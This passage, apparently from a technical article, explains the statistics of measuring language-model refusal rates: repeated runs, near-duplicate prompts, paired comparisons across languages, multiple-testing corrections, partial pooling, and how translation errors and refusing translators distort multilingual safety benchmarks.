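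Repeating each prompt reduces the variance more when the model's answers are less predictable. In one of Miller's examples, where the probabilities across prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half. Unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove variation between runs, unless temperature 0 is the setting of interest. At temperature 0, the model may always refuse a prompt that it otherwise refuses 60% of the time, and never refuse one that it otherwise refuses 40% of the time. This turns variation between runs of the same prompt into variation between prompts, which more runs cannot reduce. In the example where every refusal probability is equally common, the variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

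### How often refusals change from run to run

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured this variation for refusals. He or she gave four open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 876 harmful prompts from the English collections AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A Claude model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial help or compliance.

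| Model | Prompts whose label changed at least once | Prompts with fewer than 16 of 20 labels alike |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% |

The first column overstates how unstable refusals are, because a prompt counts as changed if just one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. Some of the changes were between refusal and partial help. With only two labels, the average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

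Labels also changed more often at the higher temperature. When only the seed varied, between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and between 12.6% and 23.6% at temperature 1. A model at temperature 0 should in principle always give the same answer, but small rounding differences in the hardware can alter it. The judge can also label identical answers differently. Among prompts whose five answers at temperature 0 were identical, Larsen found mixed labels in 1 of 643 cases for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

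We can also use these figures to estimate roughly how much extra runs would help. On average, 94.4% of Llama's 20 answers to a prompt had that prompt's most common label, so the within-prompt variance is at most about 0.944 × 0.056, or 0.053. Llama refused 79.3% of the time, so the total variance is about 0.793 × 0.207, or 0.164. At most about a third of the total variance is therefore within prompts, and unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by less than a fifth. For Gemma, the upper limit on within-prompt variance is about a fifth of the total, but for Qwen 3 the limit is too high to be informative.

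Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt when a test mixes temperatures. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time, and three answers matched it 95.1%. Repeated answers help show whether a model reliably refuses a particular prompt and can reveal an occasional harmful answer that a single run would miss, but they do little to make a category's refusal rate more precise.

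Instability also varied by type of harm, which Larsen assigned by keyword. Fewer than 16 labels matched for 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clearer guidance on self-harm. This may be true, but with only 15 prompts, the Wilson interval for the self-harm rate extends from 0% to 20%, the share Larsen found for misinformation.

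### Near-duplicate prompts

All the intervals so far assume that the prompts are independent, but prompts made from the same template are not. ALERT used templates to fill small categories. Similarly, a designer who needs more bread prompts can write "Explain how to bake rye bread at home" and then substitute wheat, barley and oat bread. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the other three, so they add little information.

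Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which Anglin applies to text classification:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

effective number of prompts = n ÷ design effect

Here B is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between templates. The prompts count as independent if ρ is 0, and each template counts as a single prompt if ρ is 1. Twenty prompts from five templates of four, with a ρ of 0.5, have a design effect of 2.5, so they estimate the refusal rate only as precisely as eight independent prompts would.

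When results differ between templates, an analyst can use a clustered standard error to estimate how much precision is lost because prompts share a template. The analyst subtracts the overall rate from each result (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise), adds up these deviations within each template, squares the totals, sums the squares, divides by n², where n is the number of prompts, and takes the square root. If the deviations within a template have the same sign, their total is large. Suppose there are 20 prompts, four from each of five templates, and the model refuses every prompt from four templates and none from the fifth. The refusal rate is 80%, and the ordinary standard error is 8.9 points. The clustered standard error is 17.9 points, the same as five independent prompts would give.

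The correction can be large in real data. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered errors were 3.05 times as large on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in several languages. An average over ten translations of a prompt is therefore much less informative than an average over ten separate prompts. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason in games, found the same problem with Wilson intervals when repeated trials shared a prompt. Intervals that allowed for the shared prompts were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the ordinary ones.

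Clustered standard errors can also be unreliable in small categories. If a model refuses all 20 prompts, every deviation from the mean is zero, so the clustered standard error is zero too. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors had poor coverage when there was little data. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

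Anglin's simpler remedy is to put the effective number of prompts into the Wilson formula, and to reduce that number further when there are few groups. In simulations with 5 to 50 groups, the resulting intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. For 20 refusals in 20, the lower limit falls from 84% to 68% with eight effective prompts, and to 51% with the further reduction for having only five templates. The adjusted limits depend on ρ, which cannot be estimated from a category in which every prompt was refused. An analyst has to estimate it from other models or categories, which is possible only if the designer has published which prompts came from which template.

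## Comparing languages and searching through many categories

The second premise is about the gap between two rates, both of which are uncertain. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 baking prompts in English and 80 of the same prompts translated into Somali. The Wilson intervals run from 83% to 94% for English and from 71% to 87% for Somali. Their overlap does not settle whether the gap is due to chance, because an analyst can match the answers prompt by prompt.

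### Matching the prompts

In a paired comparison, a prompt that the model refuses in both languages adds nothing to the gap, and neither does one that it refuses in neither. Only the prompts that it refuses in one language and not in the other, called discordant prompts, carry information:

gap = (prompts refused only in English − prompts refused only in Somali) ÷ n

variance of the gap = (discordant share − gap²) ÷ n

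The discordant share is the number of discordant prompts divided by the total, n. Miller gives an equivalent formula for two models that answer the same questions:

variance of the gap = (variance in English + variance in Somali − 2 × covariance) ÷ n

The covariance is positive if the model tends to refuse the same prompts in English and Somali. The more the two sets of refusals overlap, the smaller the uncertainty in the difference between the two refusal rates. The table shows two invented models with identical refusal rates on 100 prompts.

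| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in both languages | 79 | 72 |
| Refused only in English | 11 | 18 |
| Refused only in Somali | 1 | 8 |
| Refused in neither | 9 | 2 |
| Gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of the gap | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.006 | 0.076 |

The exact McNemar test treats each discordant prompt as a coin toss, equally likely to fall on the English or the Somali side if the language makes no difference. Model A has 12 discordant prompts, 11 of them on the English side. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 26 are at least that lopsided in either direction, so the p-value is 26 ÷ 4,096, or 0.006. Model B's split of 18 to 8 is much more likely to occur by chance. Its refusals in the two languages are unrelated, so pairing doesn't reduce the standard error compared with using separate prompts in each language.

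In a small category, the test can detect only a large difference. Five discordant prompts that all fall on the same side give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. In a category of ten prompts, the model would have to refuse at least six more in English than in Somali for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. But over all 100 prompts of SomaliBench, Gemma's split of 40 to 0 has a p-value of about two in a trillion.

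### How many prompts a comparison needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. With one answer per prompt, Miller's formula for the number of prompts becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per prompt ÷ gap²

where 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% and 0.84 gives a power of 80%. Suppose the true refusal rates are 95% in English and 90% in another language. With separate prompts in each language, the variance per prompt is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 0.1375, and the formula gives about 430 prompts per language. With matched prompts, the variance per prompt is the discordant share minus the square of the gap.

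| Refused only in English | Refused only in the other language | Matched prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 4.5% | about 430 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | about 310 |
| 6% | 1% | about 210 |
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |

The first row describes unrelated refusals, and the last describes the best possible case. The exact test needs slightly more prompts than the formula gives when few prompts are discordant. Tedeschi and colleagues set a minimum of 100 prompts per category for ALERT, which is too few to detect a five-point gap reliably. With 15 prompts, the true gap would have to be nearly 50 points to give 80% power, even if every change went in the same direction.

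M-ALERT, by Friedrich and colleagues, shows roughly how much pairing helps in practice. It reports how often a model's answers to the same prompt got the same safety label in two languages. For Cohere's Command R, 91.8% of the English answers and about 86% of the Italian ones were safe, and the labels matched for 87.0% of the prompts. So about 9.4% of the prompts got a safe answer only in English and 3.5% only in Italian. In this case, pairing reduces both the variance of the gap and the number of prompts needed by 36%.

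Friedrich and colleagues' models sampled their answers, so the labels would not match perfectly even between two English runs. They argue that one might expect a 100% match across languages, since a model has no obvious reason to behave differently, but this does not account for sampling. A second English run would show how many of the mismatches have nothing to do with language.

Extra runs help more when comparing two languages than when estimating a single rate. When the same prompts are hard in both languages, much of the variation between prompts cancels, so variation between runs makes up a larger share of the total. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

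### The cost of looking everywhere

A benchmark with 18 categories in ten languages, like MultiJail, has 180 category-language cells. Suppose each cell holds 15 prompts and the true refusal rate is 90% in all of them, so there are no real differences to find. Each cell has a 1.27% chance of showing ten or fewer refusals (a rate of 67% or less). Across 180 cells, about two such results are expected, and if the cells are independent, the chance of at least one is 90%. About 37 cells would show a refusal rate of 100%.

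A reader of this table will probably notice the two low cells and look for a reason. Checking the intervals would not help, because the 95% Wilson interval for 10 refusals out of 15 is 42% to 85%, which excludes the true rate. A 95% interval misses the true rate about one time in twenty, and a reader who picks out the most extreme of 180 results is selecting the ones whose intervals miss it.

Corrections for multiple testing make the threshold depend on the number of tests. Both common corrections start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. With m tests, the Holm correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ m, the next with 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on, accepting results until one fails. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05 ÷ m, finds the largest k that passes, and accepts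 that result and all those with smaller p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, provided the tests are independent or positively related.

Holm suits a claim that a particular language is weak in a particular category. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing cells to examine further, where a few false positives do little harm. Both can miss real failures. With 180 tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.00028, so a cell of 15 prompts would need seven or fewer refusals (47% or less) to count as lower than 90%.

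The result also depends on which tests an analyst counts. An analyst who looks through 180 cells and reports three has to correct for all 180. The safest course is to write down the comparisons before collecting the data.

### A planned comparison that narrowly fails

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, from October 2026, planned its tests in this way. Each of its main comparisons is between two versions of the same harmful request, with a different part of each translated into Chinese or Spanish. The same statistics apply, although these differences are not language gaps in the usual sense. The study has 190 matched prompts, and its plan listed six tests on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek. Four compare refusal rates between the two versions, and the other two test whether the Spanish difference is larger than the Chinese one.

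| Test | Difference | Discordant prompts | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Spanish minus Chinese | 5.8 points | – | under 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 5.3 points | 12 to 2 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| DeepSeek, Spanish | 5.3 points | 12 to 2 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| Gemini, Chinese | 5.3 points | 13 to 3 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
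| DeepSeek, Chinese | −0.5 points | 2 to 3 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Gemini, Spanish minus Chinese | 0.0 points | – | about 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Each of the three differences of 5.3 points would be significant on its own. But the Holm procedure stops at the second row, where the p-value of 0.013 is above the threshold of 0.010, so none of the three passes. All three would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on the same six tests. When the researchers applied that correction to all 46 tests they ran, the two Spanish differences passed and the Chinese one narrowly failed. The study reports that all three differences failed because its plan specified Holm.

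A non-significant result does not show that the differences are zero. If the true difference is 5.3 points and discordant prompts are as common as they were here, a test needs about 200 matched prompts for 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, and about 300 at Holm's threshold of 0.010.

Whether the differences pass the planned Holm correction also depends on very few labels. With a second judge's labels for the same answers, both Spanish differences pass, at adjusted p-values of 0.017 and 0.025. These p-values imply splits of 12 to 1 and 11 to 1 instead of 12 to 2, so a net change of one or two discordant prompts was enough to change the result. The treatment of empty answers also matters at this scale. Gemini returned no text for ten of the prompts in the analysis. The researchers treated these as missing, and counting them as non-refusals would have inflated one difference by 1.0 points and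 another by 1.5.

After seeing the first results, the researchers added GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4. Mistral had a larger Spanish difference of 13.7 points, with 28 discordant prompts in one direction and 2 in the other. This difference remains significant after a Holm correction over all twelve tests on the four models (adjusted p ≈ 0.00001), and it is 12.1 points with the second judge's labels. The test was exploratory, but chance is a very poor explanation for the result. GPT-5.4-mini's differences were less than two points, but it refused at least 97% of the prompts in every version, which left little room for a larger difference.

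The study started with 300 prompts, the number that the Holm threshold would have required, and lost 110 of them. It dropped 55 because three language models could not agree on where the parts of the request began and ended. Another 55 failed automatic checks of meaning and naturalness in at least one version, or lacked a verdict. The losses were very uneven:

| Source group | Sampled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
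| Copyright | 45 | 0 |
| Chemical and biological | 20 | 3 |
| Misinformation | 34 | 20 |
| Cybercrime | 48 | 39 |
| Other illegal activity | 48 | 40 |
| Harassment | 21 | 20 |
| General harm | 15 | 12 |
| AdvBench (all topics) | 69 | 56 |

Copyright, chemical and biological prompts account for 62 of the 110. Poor translation cannot be the whole reason, because the checking model marked 24 copyright prompts as having lost their original meaning even in the unchanged English version. For most of the chemical and biological prompts, it returned no verdict. The results therefore don't measure refusals on copyright, the topic on which Larsen found them to be least stable, and barely measure refusals on chemical and biological weapons. Any benchmark that filters its translations automatically can lose categories like this while the total number of prompts still looks adequate.

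Refusals were easier to label than harmful answers. The two judges agreed on refusals with a kappa of 0.95 for both Gemini and DeepSeek, compared with 0.88 on harmful answers. Two people then labelled 185 answers from all four models. The main judge matched the human verdict on 182 of them for refusal (kappa 0.92) and on 178 for harmfulness (kappa 0.78). The human verdict differed on six of the 20 answers that the judge called harmful. The researchers made refusal their main outcome because a pilot had shown an even wider contrast between the two kinds of label.

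### Llama 3.2 and the Italian tax prompts

In the abstract of the first version of M-ALERT, Friedrich and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 is highly unsafe in the tax evasion category in Italian but remains safe in the other languages. This result is one cell in a table of ten models, 32 categories and five languages, and a search through that many cells can produce such a result by chance.

The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model gave safe answers to 100% of the prompts in English, 99.7% in German and Spanish, 99.4% in French and 79.9% in Italian. All the published rates for the category are multiples of 1/328, which implies 328 prompts. The model therefore gave no unsafe answers in English, one each in German and Spanish, two in French and 66 in Italian. The Wilson interval for the Italian rate runs from 75% to 84%.

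Every English answer was safe, so all 66 discordant prompts had a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in the other language, which gives a p-value of about 3 in 10²⁰. Comparing English with the other four languages for every model and category takes 1,280 tests, so Holm's first threshold is 0.00004, and the p-value is far below it.

Near-duplicate prompts made from ALERT's templates could weaken this conclusion. But the Italian result would miss the threshold only if the 328 prompts provided as much information as fewer than about 80 independent ones, a design effect of more than four. That is possible if the category was built from a few templates, but otherwise chance does not explain the result.

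Other models show whether the problem is specific to Llama 3.2:

| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0% | 98.5% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 98.8% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.8% | 97.3% | 89.3% | 98.8% | 84.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
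| Gemma-2-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Four models from two developers do worst in Italian, which suggests that the Italian prompts share a feature that makes them harder to recognize as harmful. Another possible explanation is that the developers used little Italian safety data. Llama 3.1 and Gemma handle the same category almost perfectly in Italian, so neither the prompts nor the judge makes an unsafe label inevitable. The prompts could still be part of the cause, because one model may refuse a distorted request that another answers.

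For the first version, a single program translated all the prompts, and some of the published Italian examples leave out part of the original. Experts checked 100 random prompts per language and judged 92% of the Italian ones correct. At that rate, about 26 of the 328 tax prompts would be wrong, too few to account for 66 unsafe answers. But the errors may not be spread evenly, and most could fall in this category if the program mistranslated a recurring tax term.

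Friedrich and colleagues favour the explanation that the models' safety behaviour differs between languages. For another gap, in which Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55% of the propaganda prompts in English and 96.5% in German, they checked the translations and labels by hand and found them accurate. For tax, they present one Llama 3 example, whose Italian wording is stiff but keeps the intent. Their revised version, with prompts retranslated by several programs, reports exactly the same Italian rate for Llama 3 as before, 67.7%, so the figure may come from the old answers. A native speaker could settle much of the question by checking the 66 Italian prompts to which Llama 3.2 gave unsafe answers.

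Some of M-ALERT's other category findings depend less on a single cell. Nearly all models score well on hate speech and poorly on propaganda and cannabis, whatever the language. Leaving out propaganda and cannabis raises the models' overall scores by about two points, which is as large as many of the differences between languages.

The colour coding of the tables is more sensitive to single answers. Friedrich and colleagues call a model safe if at least 99% of its answers are safe, and unsafe if between 90% and 99% are. The category for hatred of poor people appears to have 101 prompts, so a model with one unsafe answer is rated "safe" (99.01%) and a model with two is rated "unsafe" (98.02%).

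### Partial pooling

Corrections raise the bar for calling a cell unusual, but they leave its published rate as it is. Partial pooling changes the estimate itself, by pulling each category's rate towards the average:

pooled rate = w × the category's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

w = variance between categories ÷ (variance between categories + sampling variance)

The variance between categories measures how much their true refusal rates differ. An analyst estimates it by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the variance that chance alone would produce. The sampling variance, which is the square of the standard error, shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so w rises towards 1.

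Suppose the average refusal rate is 90% and the true category rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. For a category of 15 prompts, w is 0.0025 ÷ (0.0025 + 0.006), or 0.29. If the model refuses ten of the 15, the observed rate is 67% and the pooled rate is 83%. If it refuses 200 of 300, the observed rate is the same, but w is 0.89 and the pooled rate is 69%. In the table of 180 cells with identical true rates, the estimated variance between cells would be close to zero, so pooling would correctly move nearly every cell to about 90%.

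Pooled rates are closer to the truth on average than separate ones, but they can hide a real local failure. Suppose a translator has used the wrong word for "pastry" throughout, and the model's true refusal rate on Somali pastry prompts is 60%. If the model refuses nine of the 15 prompts, as expected, the pooled estimate is 81%, which makes a shortfall of 30 points look like one of 9.

This happens because the usual method assumes that category rates follow a bell curve around the average, which makes a rate of 60% extremely improbable. Failures with a specific cause, such as a wrong word, don't follow that curve. The method also keeps the average error low across all categories, but someone responsible for safety may care most about the worst category.

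The analyst can reduce the problem with a better model, either by assuming a distribution that allows for occasional extreme categories or by pulling the Somali pastry rate towards the averages for Somali and for pastry instead of the average of the whole table. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled rates lets readers see what the pooling has changed.

An evaluator can't determine from 15 prompts, with any formula, whether a cell's low refusal rate is due to chance or a real weakness in the model, but can find out by testing the cell with new prompts. If the cell's true refusal rate is 90%, the chance that 30 new prompts will again give a rate of 67% or less is about 1 in 2,000. Because the evaluator chose the cell before collecting the new answers, this result needs no correction for the other 179 cells.

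## What translation can do to a harmful prompt

The third premise is that the translated prompts ask for the same thing as the English prompts. If some don't, the effect depends on how many prompts have faults and on how much the faults change the model's answers:

drop in the refusal rate = share of faulty prompts × (refusal rate on those prompts if correctly translated − refusal rate on them as they stand)

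Suppose 5% of the Somali baking prompts are mistranslated, and the model refuses half of these but would refuse 90% if they were translated correctly. The measured Somali refusal rate is then 2 points too low. Whatever the errors are, mistranslating 5% of the prompts cannot change the rate by more than 5 points. The error rate from a translation check is therefore the most that mistranslation could have changed the refusal rate, provided that the check finds every faulty prompt.

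### Kinds of fault

| Fault | English prompt | What the translation asks | Expected effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened intent | Explain how to bake rye bread | Explain what rye bread is | Lower |
| Intensified intent | Write a spoof bread recipe | Write a fraudulent bread recipe | Higher |
| Wrong word sense | How do I make dough at home? | How do I make money at home? | Lower here, higher if the wrong sense is alarming |
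| Lost detail | What oven temperature suits rye bread? | What temperature suits rye bread? | Lower |
| Text left in English | Explain how to bake rye bread | The same, in English | Close to the English rate |
| Unnatural phrasing | Explain how to bake rye bread | Of rye bread the home baking explain | Either |

These effects are expected rather than measured. A wrong word sense matters most for harmless control prompts. If the translator of "How do I kill a frozen program?" picks a verb that applies only to living things, a cautious model may refuse. Text left in English makes the gap in refusal rates between languages look smaller. If a tenth of the Somali prompts are still in English, a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 36. The effect of unnatural phrasing is the hardest to predict. A model may misunderstand the request and give an unusable answer, fail to recognize harm in a sentence unlike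 any in its safety training, or refuse because the wording is odd.

Translation probably made the intent of one M-ALERT prompt sound more harmful. The prompt is the main example Friedrich and colleagues give of inconsistent behaviour. The English version asks for a "fake news article" about a politician, and Llama 3.1 wrote an obvious spoof. The German version asks for a "gefälschten Artikel", and the model refused. Germans use "gefälscht" for forged banknotes and passports, so the German request sounds more like fraud and less like satire. Friedrich and colleagues judged the translation accurate, but if the phrase recurs in the propaganda category, it could explain part of Llama 3.1's 41-point difference between English and German there.

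It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other models reacted differently to the same prompts. Of the ten models in the main comparison, five gave more safe answers to the propaganda prompts in German than in English, and five gave fewer. GPT-4o's share of safe answers fell from 74% to 62%. A fault in a prompt shifts models' scores by different amounts, and even in different directions, so subtracting a fixed number of points from each score cannot correct for it.

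Another M-ALERT prompt is softened only slightly in translation. The English version asks why so many members of a religious group are criminals of a certain kind, while the Italian asks why there are so many such criminals from that group. Similarly, "Why are so many bakers late?" implies that a large share of all bakers are late, while "Why are there so many late bakers?" does not. Friedrich and colleagues present this translation as a good one, but they acknowledge that their translation programs lacked information about some cultural movements and that a phrase could be translated accurately into one language but incompletely into another.

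### Which prompt the judge reads

Suppose the Somali prompt asks only what rye bread is, and the model describes its ingredients and history. A judge given the Somali prompt treats this as a proper answer to a harmless question. If the judge is given the English original instead, it treats the answer as a failure to refuse a forbidden request, and may count the list of ingredients as partial help with baking. The answer lowers the refusal rate in both cases, but it raises the harmful-answer rate only if the judge reads the English version.

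The same problem affects harmless prompts that sound more alarming in translation. If the model refuses to answer the question about killing a program because the Somali verb suggests a living victim, a judge reading the English text records a needless refusal.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small open models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that are easy to mistake for unsafe. The judge used the English originals as its reference. Qwen 2.5 refused 6.4% of the safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in eleven other languages. Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Translations that made safe prompts sound more harmful could explain some of Qwen's extra refusals, and translations that softened unsafe prompts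 could explain some of the drop in Llama's refusals.

Judging answers against the English prompt holds every language to the same standard, but it attributes the translator's mistakes to the model. If a judge labels each answer twice, once against the English prompt and once against the translation, the choice of prompt matters for the answers whose labels differ.

### A study that recorded its failed translations

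In a study published in October 2026, Al Sahili and colleagues translated 2,113 items from seven English sources into eleven languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Bengali and Persian. Four of the sources are collections of safety prompts, one contains real conversations with chatbots, and two contain mathematics problems.

They call the method "reasoning-guided" because a reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of translation instructions. The researchers tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed keeping the original intent, including harmful intent. That combination produced structurally valid outputs for 68 of the 70 items. GPT-5.1 did so for all 70, but would have cost about $145 for the whole collection instead of $97.

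"Structurally valid" means that a program could read the output and found text in all the right places. In the conversations and one of the safety collections, 978 translations, about one in seven, failed such checks. The researchers had GPT-4o translate the failed items again from the English, which recovered 392 of them. Further attempts, which they did not fully log, recovered all but four, so these two subsets ended with 6,816 of 6,820 translations, or 99.94%. The other five sources have no comparable repair log.

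The 99.94% coverage figure can include incorrect translations and text that was never translated. The researchers ran a language-detection program over all seven sources and found 274 items, 1.2% of those audited, that had passed the structural checks but were still in English. Of these, 179 were from XSTest, where they made up 3.6% of the translations. Leaving untranslated items in the Turkish test at that rate would have made Llama's 28-point drop look about one point smaller. The researchers excluded the untranslated items from all comparisons between languages.

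The repairs also mean that roughly a seventh of the items in the two subsets come from a different translation process than the rest. If one language needed more repairs than another, the mix of translators differs between languages.

### What the quality checks miss

Checks of meaning are harder than checks of structure. The four common ones have different blind spots.

Back-translation means translating the Somali prompt back into English with a second translator and comparing the result with the original. Al Sahili and colleagues did this for up to 100 items per source and language, using a separate translation program, and measured the similarity with LaBSE, which represents sentences as lists of numbers. The average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.95 for each source. They expect these scores to understate the quality of the translations, because the second program adds errors. But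 back-translation can also conceal errors. A good program turns clumsy Somali into fluent English. If a Somali word can mean either "spoof" or "forged", the program may produce the meaning the English author intended while the tested model responds to the other. Dropping a short word such as "without" may reverse the request but barely change the average similarity score.

Learned quality scores come from programs trained on human ratings of translations. For M-ALERT, Friedrich and colleagues used one such program, COMET, to choose among translations from three systems. Google Translate supplied 67% of the chosen translations, TowerInstruct 21% and Opus-MT 12%. The team dropped a prompt if none of its translations scored above 0.5, which removed 0.2% of the prompts.

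The average COMET score rose from 0.82 in their first version, which used only Opus-MT, to 0.86, but a rise was almost inevitable because they used COMET to select the translations. The score from a second program, MetricX, which they didn't use for selection, also improved slightly, from 0.99 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 (best) to 25 (worst). The share of translations that human reviewers judged correct rose from 93% to 95%, but with 100 prompts per language, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

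These translation quality scores are not comparable between languages. In the study by Al Sahili and colleagues, Bengali had the highest average score, at 0.86, and Arabic the lowest, at 0.81, but they warn that this does not show that the Bengali translations are better. As a later section describes, measured quality explains only about 1% of the prompt-specific gaps between languages. This may mean that translation matters little or that the scores don't reflect the faults that matter.

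A language model can also assess translations, but the result depends heavily on the question it is given. Al Sahili and colleagues used Gemma 3 12B in two tests. In the first, it compared each translation with the English original and rated 99.6% as preserving the intent or the mathematical content. It rated only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items as softened. In the second, it labelled each prompt harmful or benign from a single language version. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation.

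The first figure is probably lower than the true rate of softening, because models tend to be lenient when they compare two texts. The second includes Gemma's own mistakes, since it agreed with the original labels for only 88.7% of the English prompts. For the translations, it agreed 85.2% to 88.4% of the time. The difference of at most 3.5 points roughly indicates how much the translations changed the labels.

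Gemma's rate of change from harmful to benign was 7.1% for Turkish. If every one of those changes had prevented a refusal, they would explain about a quarter of Llama's 28-point drop in Turkish. The rate is probably higher for XSTest, whose prompts are borderline by design, but it would have to be about four times as high to explain the whole drop. Most of the drop therefore has another cause, unless the Turkish prompts have faults that Gemma cannot detect. That remains possible because Gemma also judged the models' answers, so a misreading could affect both the translation check and the refusal rates.

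### Checks by native speakers

Native speakers can notice most of what programs overlook, but they are expensive, so designers usually have them check a sample or correct a machine's draft. For LinguaSafe, Ning and colleagues combined machine and human work in four steps:

1. Google Translate or a language model translates the English prompt.
2. A language model lists the errors as critical, major or minor, and scores from 0 to 1 how well the translation serves as a safety test.
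3. If the score is below a threshold, a language model rewrites the translation.
4. A native or near-native speaker reviews the result and corrects it.

Ning and colleagues then analysed errors in a random sample of 500 Bengali and Malay entries. Plain machine translation had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. The full procedure reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. The errors counted include mistranslations and omissions, but also punctuation and date-format errors, so many may leave the request unchanged. The remaining errors could shift the refusal rate by at most 12 points in Bengali and 3 in Malay. Without the repairs, the limit in Bengali would have been 71 points, enough to explain almost any gap between languages.

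The procedure's instructions allow a reviewer to make a translated prompt more harmful but never less. This protects against softening, the fault that designers worry about most, but nobody makes the English prompts more harmful to match. If more harmful prompts get more refusals, the rule raises the refusal rate in the translated languages and can hide a real gap with English. Reviewers also adapt names, currencies and places, which turns some translations into localised prompts.

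Small samples limit what human checks can establish. In a typical check, reported in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), an annotator reviewed 100 randomly chosen machine translations in each language and agreed with about 97% of them on average. For a language with exactly 97 good translations out of 100, the Wilson interval runs from 92% to 99%, so between 1% and 8% of all its prompts could be faulty. Al Sahili and colleagues plan to have bilingual reviewers check 15 items per language, ten of them about safety. Even if all 15 were correct, the lower limit of the interval would be only 80%.

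A low translation error rate can still be large compared with the gap between languages. In M-ALERT, reviewers judged about 5% of the translations incorrect, while Mistral-Small's safe rates in the four translated languages were only two to three points above its English rate. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check a sample of the human translations, with a target of at least 97% correct. If the translations met that target, errors could account for up to 3 points of a gap. That is enough to cover the 2.7 points by which GPT-4's unsafe rate in high-resource languages exceeded its English rate, but well short of the 9.2-point gap for low-resource languages.

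Reviewers who see the English original next to the translation know what the translation is supposed to mean, so they may accept an ambiguous phrase that a model, seeing only the translation, interprets differently. M-ALERT's reviewers, who were its authors and their close colleagues, accepted "gefälschten Artikel".

### Translators that refuse

Many of the best translation programs are now general language models with safety training, and they sometimes refuse to translate a harmful prompt. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta and two universities, examined these refusals with toxic texts in 17 languages. The researchers wanted to translate social media posts and comments into English so that an English classifier could detect the toxic ones. Their translator, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to translate some posts, so they trained a copy of it on translation examples, and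 the copy refused less often in every language.

A program counted the refusals, and people checked a sample of at least ten per dataset. All the sampled cases in Thai and German were real refusals, but only 75% were in Malayalam and 40% in Levantine Arabic, so the program overcounted in those last two languages. The retrained copy translated every sampled text. Although it refused less often, the whole system got better at detecting toxic texts in only 11 of the 17 languages, mainly those with plenty of training text.

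The study translated into English and benchmark designers translate out of it, but both use the same kind of model. If the translating model refuses a harmful prompt, that prompt may go missing from the benchmark or stay in English. The refusal may even be recorded as the translation. The tested model then receives "I'm sorry, I can't translate that" and offers to help, which counts as a non-refusal.

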